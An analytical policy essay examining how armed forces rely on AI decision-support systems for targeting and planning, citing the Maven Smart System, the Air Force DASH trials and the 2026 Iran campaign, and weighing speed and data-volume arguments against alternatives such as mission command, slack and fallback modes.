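# Alternatives to Relying on Machine-Generated Decisions in Future Military Operations

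## What it means to rely on a machine for a military decision

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, choose targets, draft plans and write orders. AI decision-support systems do much of this work. They are software that filters information, ranks targets or proposes plans for a person who makes the formal decision. Machine output is anything the software gives that person, whether a one-line alert, a ranked list or a finished plan.

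Militaries have used computers to help make decisions for decades. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the American air-defence network SAGE began operating in the late 1950s. It collected radar reports from around the edges of the continental United States, turned them into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Developers now train such systems on large amounts of data instead, to recognise a tank in a video feed or draft a briefing.

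Commanders have always depended on others for most of the work of gathering information and preparing decisions. They have a staff of officers and specialists for this because nobody can absorb all the information a large operation produces. Software now does part of the staff's work, and many planners say the speed and data volume of modern war leave them no choice. Judging that claim requires understanding what it means to rely on a machine, which a single strike can illustrate.

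### One strike, from sensor to approval

In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through an imagined case in which analysts ask a system to find targets in their area. From the raw sensor data to the weapon, there are five points at which software can do something that people used to do.

1. It can filter. Satellites, drones and intercepted calls yield far more than anyone can look at, so the software picks out what seems to matter. Nobody looks at the rest.
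2. It can summarise. The system combines enemy commanders' intercepted messages, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts about unusual movement into one account of what is at the site.
3. It can rank. The analysts receive a list of targets in order of priority, each with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.
4. It can recommend. An analyst picks a target and asks for options, and the system returns several courses of action (possible plans), each pairing an aircraft or other platform with a munition. Then new intelligence shows that the target is about to move. The analyst asks again, this time using only what is already on station, and the one available munition has a larger blast radius.
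5. It can act. In the memo's case it does not: an officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. With another kind of weapon, software could also make the engagement.

The commander's approval comes last, after four rounds of selection have determined what there is to approve. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) compares a decision, as the output of a process, to a dinner made from a recipe, where changing an ingredient changes the dish before anyone sits down to eat. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue, without giving measurements, that as software takes over more of the filtering and prioritising, the person can slide from decision-maker to supervisor while keeping full formal authority.

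Human staffs also filter and frame information, and not always well. The US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs show them unrefined data, according to War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet. But a commander can ask an analyst what she left out and why. The equivalent for software is verification, which means checking the output against evidence that did not come from the machine. The confidence level beside a target is not such evidence, because the same software produced it.

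### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the two loops

An autonomous weapon does the fifth thing on the list. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once it has been activated. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The directive does not cover decision-support systems, which only give advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider this a serious gap. They think policymakers have left these systems alone because they wrongly presume that software that only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. The boundary of the regulated category is also disputed. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons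 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

People usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" if nothing happens until that person acts, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the system acts without further human intervention. For years, these were commentators' terms rather than official ones. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons directive in 2023, observed that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

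The phrase has since entered American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV and based on the unpublished text, says the doctrine describes current practice as "in the loop", with a human initiating actions. The doctrine also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, an arrangement that amounts to "on the loop", though the text does not use that term. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

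The American colonel John Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Planners call this the OODA loop, and the case for military AI often rests on completing it faster than the enemy. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems mainly in the observing and orienting phases, where they turn raw intelligence into a coherent picture. They then enter the deciding phase by generating and ranking courses of action.

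A commander can be "in the loop" in the strictest sense, because nothing fires without approval, even when software has done nearly all the observing and most of the orienting. Terms like "in the loop" describe who initiates the action, but reliance depends on whether that person could have reached the decision without the software.

### What American forces use now

The Maven Smart System is the most prominent example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* that when the project began, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. The present system, built by the data-analytics company Palantir, overlays sensor data, satellite imagery and information on enemy and friendly troops, and it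 can turn a detected threat into a set of strike options for a commander, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven from the start. Before the first strikes, Maven, used with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting cited in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026). American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley gave the 38-day total in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

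Stanley also testified that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. That figure covers the whole process and does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who called the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, so Maven's part in the error remains uncertain.

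GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial chat models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Personnel use it for planning documents, logistics, administration and travel forms. By September, 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another official.

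Agent Network is closer to the fighting. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, adds that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. By that description, it is a far-reaching decision-support system that covers every point on the list above except the last.

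Much of this year's push for military AI comes from a January strategy memorandum by the Department of War (2026), the current administration's name for the Defense Department. In the memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "speed wins". GenAI.mil and Agent Network are two of the strategy's seven flagship projects.

### A test for reliance

The people responsible for a military decision rely on a machine if they could not reach the decision well enough and in time without its output. Counts of users and targets measure how much a force uses its software, but not whether it relies on the software in this sense.

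A headquarters relies on a machine for a decision if its available people, working without the machine's output, could not reach even a minimally acceptable decision before it lost its value. The same program can therefore be a convenience for one headquarters and indispensable for another, because their people, deadlines and standards differ.

An officer may run her orders through a spelling checker every day of her career and never rely on it. Without the checker, an order would go out a minute later, perhaps with a village's name misspelt. That error could matter if two villages have similar names, but a second reader would catch it. Much of the use of GenAI.mil is probably of this kind.

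Automatic missile defence is at the other extreme. A ship under attack by several missiles at once may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a crew to calculate and order the intercepts by hand. In the older text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, though not to select humans as targets. Such a system is an autonomous weapon because it acts instead of advising the crew, who rely on it completely.

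Complete reliance on a machine can be less troubling than it sounds, depending on what the machine is predicting. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, distinguish predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Predicting a missile's path is largely a physical problem, and engineers can test the answer on a range, whereas judging what the people in a building are doing is a problem of human behaviour.

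The machine-ranked target list falls in between. Whether a military relies on it depends on the tempo of operations, even when the software is the same. Experienced analysts with the underlying intelligence can rank a dozen candidate targets themselves in a week, but they cannot produce a thousand targets by the next day. Stanley told Congress that analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan sifted drone footage by hand and that larger operations took more people. American forces selected targets before Maven, but they could not have done so at the rate of the Iran campaign with the staff they had.

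This kind of reliance can also deepen without anyone choosing it. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), an official says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. If the old tools are gone and analysts forget how to work with them, *t* grows even though the war has not sped up. A single anonymous source familiar with the programme gave the Washington Post a consistent account, saying that the Pentagon had become heavily dependent on the platform.

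The phrase "well enough" makes the test hard to apply. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. War on the Rocks cautions that the trial lasted only two weeks and that a single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand. If these results hold, planners with twenty minutes to spare can still produce plans without the machine, and whether they rely on it depends on whether a commander can accept a 48 percent viability rate. Unaided human judgment is not a safe baseline either. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators attributed the disaster to human error.

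Reliance also differs from automation bias, which is following wrong machine advice when the evidence to reject it is available. Staff who have a week to check a machine-generated list, and all the information they need to do so, can still approve a bad one. A ship's crew can need its missile defence system even if they distrust it.

### Four ways to rely less

A force that wants to rely less on machine output can change *t*, *T*, or what it accepts as good enough. The options fall into four kinds, which can be combined.

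People can make their own judgment before they consult the machine. For example, an analyst can write down her own ranking before she opens the software's, so that her decision would stand even without the software's output. This takes time that a crew with only seconds to respond does not have.

A force can also maintain its human decision-making capacity, meaning the trained people, current knowledge, time and authority it needs to decide without the machine. All of these can decline while everything appears to be going well. War on the Rocks warns of staffs that get out of practice at planning by themselves and then cannot do it when the network goes down or the data turns out to be corrupt.

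The next option is to reduce the number of decisions that must be made quickly. Under mission command, superiors state the purpose and subordinates decide how to achieve it, so fewer questions have to wait for an answer from headquarters. Forces can also think through some decisions in advance. American army planners already mark "decision points", moments when they expect the commander to face a particular choice, and list the possible responses in what is essentially a spreadsheet. According to E-International Relations, however, such a plan can become rigid when the enemy does something the planners didn't expect.

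Finally, a force can prepare fallback modes, which are ways of continuing the work when the usual system is unavailable or no longer trusted. Often this means working manually with maps, radio and spreadsheets, more slowly and to a standard set in advance. Two events around the start of the war with Iran show why a force might need a fallback. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology, including the model inside Maven, and gave them six months to remove it. In the early days of the war, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley.

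## Whether the speed of war leaves no alternative

Most ways of relying less on machines cost time, and many planners say that modern war leaves no time to spend. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Machines decide faster than people.
3. People cannot keep pace with machines.
4. So people must rely on machines.

Each statement is true of some decisions. But "decide" can mean ordering a shot at an incoming missile or choosing next week's targets, and what is true of the first may not be true of the second.

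In the test for reliance, *t* is the time people need to reach an acceptable decision without the machine, and *T* is the time before that decision loses its value. Speed leaves a force no alternative to relying on the machine only when *T* is shorter than *t* and the force can neither shorten *t* nor lengthen *T*.

### From Adams to hyperwar

The argument is older than the current software. Adams (2001) expected coming weapons to be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The article, *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, appeared in the US Army War College's journal sixteen years before the Pentagon began Project Maven.

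In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, named the idea "hyperwar". The word dates from the Second World War, when it meant a war fought in many theatres at once. In *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, Husain and Allen use it for a war whose speed comes from automated decisions. People give broad instructions, and machines then make thousands of individual decisions without further human input.

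Husain put the case more sharply in an interview, C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). He expected AI to shrink the OODA loop until it was "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places". He also expected it to erode the American advantage in training, since a poorer opponent could field skilled software pilots that never tire. Husain's company sold AI, so he had an interest in the forecast. Unlike Hegseth's "speed wins", though, his forecast came with qualifications. He reserved the choice to start a war for people, and he warned that too little human control, too soon, would compromise safety. Four years later, in *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) still wrote that AI "could" lead to hyperwar, and asked for safer and more explainable systems.

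Some military writers agree that war will speed up but do not conclude that machines must make the decisions. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) expect machines to make observing, orienting and acting much faster. They think deciding will still require a person, because it draws on judgment and professional experience that computation does not replace. They worry more about who that person will be, arguing that a political leader who can see the battlefield live and act on it at once may bypass the staff and the local commander, and may find a pre-emptive war more tempting.

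### Forty seconds and six hours

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. This distance is realistic because the curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming five metres above the waves from a radar 20 metres up until the missile is about that close. The missile will reach the ship in 40 seconds.

The crew have much less than 40 seconds to decide. Suppose they want to hit the missile 10 kilometres out. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes 10 seconds to get there. The missile reaches that point about 26 seconds after detection, so the crew must launch within 16 seconds. In that time they have to recognise the track, rule out a friendly aircraft, pick a weapon and give the order. Against five missiles at once, they would have about three seconds for each.

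People cannot react fast enough here, and training will not change that. Breaking Defense (2019) listed missile salvos and massed cyberattacks by networks of hijacked computers as cases where events already moved too fast for human decision-makers. But *T* depends partly on equipment. A radar aircraft that detected the same missile at 200 kilometres would give the crew nearly five minutes.

A planned air strike runs on a different timescale. The table shows an invented six-hour cycle, in minutes. The planning times are rounded from a US Air Force experiment described below, and the other figures are illustrative.

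| Step | People draw up the plan | Software draws up the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target | 60 | 60 |
| Draw up a course of action | 19 | 1 |
| Legal review and approval | 45 | 45 |
| Write orders and brief crews | 56 | 56 |
| Fuel and arm the aircraft | 60 | 60 |
| Fly to the target | 90 | 90 |
| Assess the damage | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 360 | 342 |

The software saves 18 minutes, or 5 percent. Software that planned instantly would save only one minute more. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part takes.

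But saving 18 minutes can also determine whether a strike succeeds. In a hypothetical case, armed aircraft are already circling nearby when a mobile rocket launcher appears, and the launcher will drive away in 20 minutes. Approval takes five minutes and the flight takes six. The whole strike takes 30 minutes with human planning, which is too late, but only 12 with software. Software saves the same 18 minutes in both cases, but the cases differ in how much of the cycle is planning and whether the target stays in place.

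Software can also shorten the steps in other rows of the table. Stanley's testimony that targeting in the Iran war went from weeks to hours suggests that staff work used to take up far more of the cycle than it does in the table. As those steps shrink, though, physical constraints account for a growing share of the remaining time. The officer who commanded the experimental unit behind the Air Force trials told SIGNAL Media, for *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, that aircraft cannot fly through a storm, however quickly somebody plans the route. Munitions set a similar limit, since a battery with eight interceptors is empty after eight shots.

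Getting permission can be the slowest step in an operation. An air battle manager is the officer or airman who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, says that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare the options for a general. If the general answers an hour later, a plan that took eight seconds is no more useful than one that took ten minutes. Commanders could shorten that wait by delegating authority beforehand, which requires no AI.

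Speed also matters when there are many plans to make. A team that needs 19 minutes for each plan can finish about 25 in an eight-hour shift. At one minute each, it could finish 480. The faster pace allows more strikes only if the available aircraft can fly more than about 25 per shift. If they can fly 200, planning is the bottleneck, even though it takes only 5 percent of each cycle.

The Iran campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 342 a day. If every target had needed its own 19-minute plan, the planning would have taken 108 hours a day, the work of about 14 teams on eight-hour shifts. The first day's thousand targets would have needed 40 teams. A large military could find enough people for this step. Finding and checking a thousand targets is a much bigger job, made difficult more by the volume of information than by the speed of planning.

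### When the faster side wins

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, calls human loops "vulnerable" and digital loops "fast and flexible". That describes a race won by whoever acts first, as in combat involving rocket launchers or missiles.

Many military decisions do not need to be made as fast as possible. If a bridge will still be standing tomorrow and new imagery arrives in half an hour, a commander who decides within one minute gains nothing and gives up the imagery. Deciding before the deadline is valuable, but deciding long before it helps only if the force can use the remaining time, for example to check the target again.

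A faster process also makes mistakes sooner. Press reports blame the strike on the school in Minab partly on outdated intelligence, and drawing up a strike plan in one minute does not update the intelligence behind it. The crew of the *Vincennes* decided quickly enough but misidentified their target.

So the premise should be narrowed to the claim that the side that makes an adequate decision in time does better than the side that does not. This claim bears on who should make the decision only if people are too slow to decide in time.

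### What the Air Force measured

The best evidence that machines are faster comes from the US Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force ran three two-week trials in Las Vegas in 2025, each covering one of the 52 decisions into which it divides command. The first, in April, covered deciding which actions are possible against a target. The other two produced most of the figures people now cite.

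DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes DASH 2, a July wargame in which six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built software to match weapons to targets that someone had already identified. The programmers often sat beside the battle managers and tested their code in 45-minute simulations of an air attack. The battle managers could call on aircraft, Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. For each task, the software gave them a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons.

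Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer, reported the results at a conference that September. People had produced three options in about 16 minutes, and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in options per minute. Ohlund gave DefenseScoop a much smaller figure, saying the software made recommendations sixteen times faster, with thirty times as many solutions. An airman who took part remembered the task taking about ten minutes without the software.

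These figures do not fit together well, because sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, not 16 times. Some of them may count only the computer's time, while others include the time people spent reading the list and choosing. The argument from speed depends on the total time, because a battle manager still has to choose after the list appears. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than anyone could check.

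Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was as accurate as people, but General Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable on a screen, and only someone who knows the weapon will catch the mistake.

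One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. This is encouraging for the company, which had only two weeks to write the program, but it also means that an ordinary programming oversight made many of the recommendations invalid. In a war, battle managers would have used those recommendations until someone found the fault.

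DASH 3 followed in September with a harder task, drawing up whole courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team again supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the problems. A few were standard, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power. The operators had one hour. They and the software started from the same briefing, about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data.

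This was the trial mentioned earlier, in which the software took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, only the best tool achieved the 97 percent viability score, while people scored 48 percent. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output.

Better test conditions might well remove some of this large gap, but probably not all of it. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew little beyond air operations, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Under pressure they forgot or misremembered what they had just read,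 whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

The best tool also started with an advantage because its makers had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Henley gives no viability figures for the other six teams, and comparing the best of seven tools with typical human performance favors the machines. The cleaned-up data might have helped the people too. If operators failed because they could not remember figures scattered over 20 pages, a good reference table could have closed part of the gap without AI, but the experiment did not include a crew with one.

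General Claude's example of a faulty plan in July involved cloud. The September simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added it by hand as airfield closures and delays. This did not test whether the software would notice cloud between an infrared sensor and its target, so the September result cannot show that developers had fixed the July fault.

Another problem is that the score measures the share of plans that would work, whereas a commander needs only one good plan for each problem. If a crew writes three plans, as in DASH 2, and each has an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 percent. The true figure would be lower because one crew's plans tend to share the same oversights, and somebody would still have to pick out the good plan. Even so, comparing 97 percent with 48 percent probably overstates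 how often the human crews would have left their commander without a workable plan.

Ohlund did not think any of the tools was ready for operational use. The framework his team uses has 13 steps towards an executable plan, and the trial covered only one of them, generating courses of action.

In a trial in May 2026, software worked out the options for dealing with a target, matched weapons to it and built a plan around the match. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports one captain as saying that his team could now do the task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour it had taken to do once the week before. That suggests a speed-up of five or six times, well below 400, and some of it must have come from the team's extra week of practice. The figure is still more useful than processing time alone because it covers people and software working together.

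After a DASH trial this summer, Ohlund said the Air Force was moving from "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous ones with no perfect answer. Henley's report on that trial, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability, though they may come later. Plans are also harder to score as valid when experts disagree about what a good answer would be.

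### Whether people can keep pace

In the Air Force trials, people chose from what machines proposed. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that as long as a person handles the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed, however fast the other steps become. The article argues for autonomy only in a specific class of decisions, and accepts that human judgment is worth the delay in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

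A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, makes a stronger version of this case. It argues that people placed inside a machine-speed system will not only slow it down but also look for ways to relieve the pressure, by approving decisions in bundles, deferring too much to the AI or changing its settings without permission. On this view, human control of such a system is at best an illusion.

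This is plausible, and it weakens the case for trying to make a very fast system safe by adding a person with a button. But it does not show that people must hand over decisions that could wait. The bundling and deferring start when a system presents choices faster than people can consider them. The enemy sets that rate in a missile attack, but a force mostly sets its own rate when it is listing buildings to bomb next week.

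The enemy's influence on the pace could grow. Big Think's *Hyperwar* describes a scenario in which thousands of units spread out across a battlefield and then converge to attack, too many for human defenders to follow. If that worked, other militaries might have to copy it to survive. The article puts this decades away, if it happens at all. AI has advanced faster than many such forecasts predicted, so the date deserves less weight than the mechanism. An opponent who can attack everywhere at once shortens *T* for decisions that used to allow hours, and a force cannot lengthen it again just by wanting more time to think.

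A commander facing this prospect has good reason to automate defences against swarms, but no reason yet to stop having people plan operations that take days to prepare. Even with swarms in use, aircraft take just as long to refuel and bridges stay in the same place.

### The case for relying on machines anyway

Someone who accepts all of this, and grants that people could do the work despite the speed of war, can still argue for relying on machines. If machine plans are both faster and better, having people do the work instead means more deaths and more lost battles. A commander who sends crews out on a worse plan for the sake of human judgment has to justify that to the crews.

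*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the Iran war. His command turned to the machine-learning tools it had out of need. One commander's judgment is not a controlled comparison, and aircraft that might have been lost are hard to count. But it is evidence from combat, where nobody had set up the problem to suit the software.

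The limits of DASH 3 also look different to those who think the speed of war leaves no alternative. The operators faced unfamiliar problems under stress, with too much to read, as staffs do in real wars. The software was built in a two-week sprint, and its makers have had more than a year since then to improve it. In that time, the general-purpose models that such tools can draw on have become far more capable.

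Suppose that in war, bad data ruins a fraction *q* of the machine's plans and leaves the rest as good as they were in Las Vegas. The share of viable plans is then 0.97 × (1 − *q*), which stays above the human planners' 48 percent until *q* passes one half. On these figures, a commander should prefer the machine's plans even if jamming, deception and stale intelligence spoiled nearly half of them and did not affect the human planners at all.

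The calculation is only as reliable as the 48 percent figure, though. If experienced planners, working on the kind of operation they trained for, produced viable plans 80 percent of the time (an invented but plausible figure), the machine would lose its advantage once bad data spoiled more than about 18 percent of its plans. War on the Rocks predicts that an adversary will try to spoil plans this way, by feeding decoy formations and false signals to headquarters that trust their software.

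The calculation also counts all bad plans as equally bad, although some are worse because their faults are harder to spot. If an operator's plan fails because she has forgotten a missile's range, a colleague may notice at once. A clearly written plan that uses the wrong sensor for the weather can go unchallenged for longer, depending on whether the headquarters still has people who know the weapons and have time to check.

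None of this changes the answer for missile defence, because people cannot do the job in 16 seconds, however skilled they are. For planning, the case for reliance depends heavily on how good the human planners are. If a force stopped training its planners because of the 97 percent figure, their score would fall, and reliance would look more justified even if the software had not improved.

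## Whether the volume of information leaves no alternative

Finding and checking a thousand targets takes far more people than planning the strikes, because someone has to review the evidence. This gives planners another argument for AI, which is that sensors now produce more data than staffs can read, so machines must read it. The argument applies even when there is no time pressure.

Suppose 50 drones film around the clock, producing 1,200 hours of video a day. If each analyst watches one feed for an eight-hour shift, watching everything takes 150 analysts. Another 50 drones would require another 150. More data therefore lengthens *t*, the time people need without the machine, whereas a faster war shortens *T*, the time before a decision loses its value. If the material takes *N* hours to go through and *P* people share the work, *t* is at least *N*/*P*. A force that keeps adding sensors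 without adding people will eventually push *t* past any deadline.

Project Maven began with the problem of too much information. According to Lawfare, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel behind the project, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This persuaded the deputy secretary of defence, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted working AI in the field by the end of the year.

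The arithmetic is sound, but the argument also assumes that a person or machine has to watch all 1,200 hours. A commander who wants to know whether a bridge is still standing can send one drone to look. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine from the 1990s, calls this a "directed telescope", meaning a trusted officer or a sensor that observes a chosen event and reports straight to the commander. This does not help much with finding mobile rocket launchers hidden in a large desert, because nobody knows where to look, so the argument from volume is strongest for searches like that.

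### Processing more or needing less

In a 1974 article, *Organization Design*, the management scholar Jay Galbraith defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information an organisation already has. The larger the difference, the more information people have to exchange while they work, because they could not plan everything beforehand.

An organisation can respond by handling more information, either by buying better information systems or by letting departments deal with each other directly instead of through their superiors. It can also reduce the information it needs, either by keeping slack (spare time, stock or people) or by giving each unit everything required to finish a job by itself.

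Slack, such as spare ammunition, can replace information. Suppose an artillery battery fires between 50 and 150 shells a day and gets a delivery every three days. If it starts with 300 shells, enough for average use, headquarters has to track its consumption in case it runs out early. If it starts with 450, it cannot run out before the next delivery, so the extra 150 shells remove the need for a daily report and for someone to read it.

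Martin van Creveld, a military historian, described the same choice for armies in *Command in War* (1985). In the passage that opens *Command and Control Theory*, he writes that an organisation short of information can process more of it, or redesign itself and its task to work with less. He adds, "These approaches are exhaustive; no others are conceivable." Like Galbraith, he thought that an organisation that does neither will perform worse. An army can end up doing neither without anyone deciding to. If the number of reports doubles and nothing else changes, people read each one less carefully.

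One of van Creveld's examples is Napoleon's army. Each corps had its own infantry, cavalry, artillery and staff, and could fight alone for a day or so until others arrived. Napoleon could therefore let his corps commanders find out and decide much that he would otherwise have had to handle himself. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power* applies the idea to modern forces: when junior leaders have authority to decide, they refer fewer decisions to their superiors and need to send them less information. Mission command is partly based on this idea.

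More data does not by itself force an army to rely on machines, because the army can organize itself to need less information. The drawbacks are that spare shells take up trucks and self-contained units duplicate equipment. Some tasks, such as searching for hidden launchers, are also hard to redesign this way.

History may be a poor guide to which response takes less work now. According to the publisher's synopsis of his book, reproduced by Powell's, van Creveld concluded that progress in command has usually come less from more advanced technology than from ways around the limits of what armies already had. He was writing about couriers, telegraphs and early computers, none of which could summarise a report. Software that can do so makes processing more information far less work than it was in 1985.

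Making information easier to process does not guarantee certainty, and the US armed forces have been over-optimistic about this before. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, *Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster, 2003) challenged the "unfounded assumption" that information technology would lift the fog of war. McMaster was then an army lieutenant colonel and later became national security adviser. The best-known claim about how many people AI can replace uses the same invasion as its baseline.

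### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell benefitted from more than 2,000 staff.

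If this is right, one person with Maven does the work of a hundred without it. But Probasco does not say what "performance" means. It could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. She also cites no source for the comparison. Her study is about how the army and its contractors built the system, and it draws on interviews with people involved and one exercise she attended in June 2023.

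The two cells also worked under different conditions. The Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who was trying to hide and with civilians nearby. An exercise can test how fast a request moves from analyst to gun, but it is a weaker test of whether the analyst has identified the target correctly.

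The head counts may not be comparable either. "Benefitted from" could include people outside the 2003 cell who supplied it with intelligence. The figure of 20 leaves out the staff of at least 21, and perhaps as many as 70, software companies, some of whose engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated the comparison but said the older cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers, which makes the two numbers look more comparable than they are in the study.

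Not all of the saving came from AI. Maven gave the corps direct access to commercial and military satellite images, which army units that coordinate artillery could not easily get before. It also passed each request digitally from the analyst to the person choosing targets and on to the firing unit, replacing a manual process. A force could have both without letting software pick out or rank anything.

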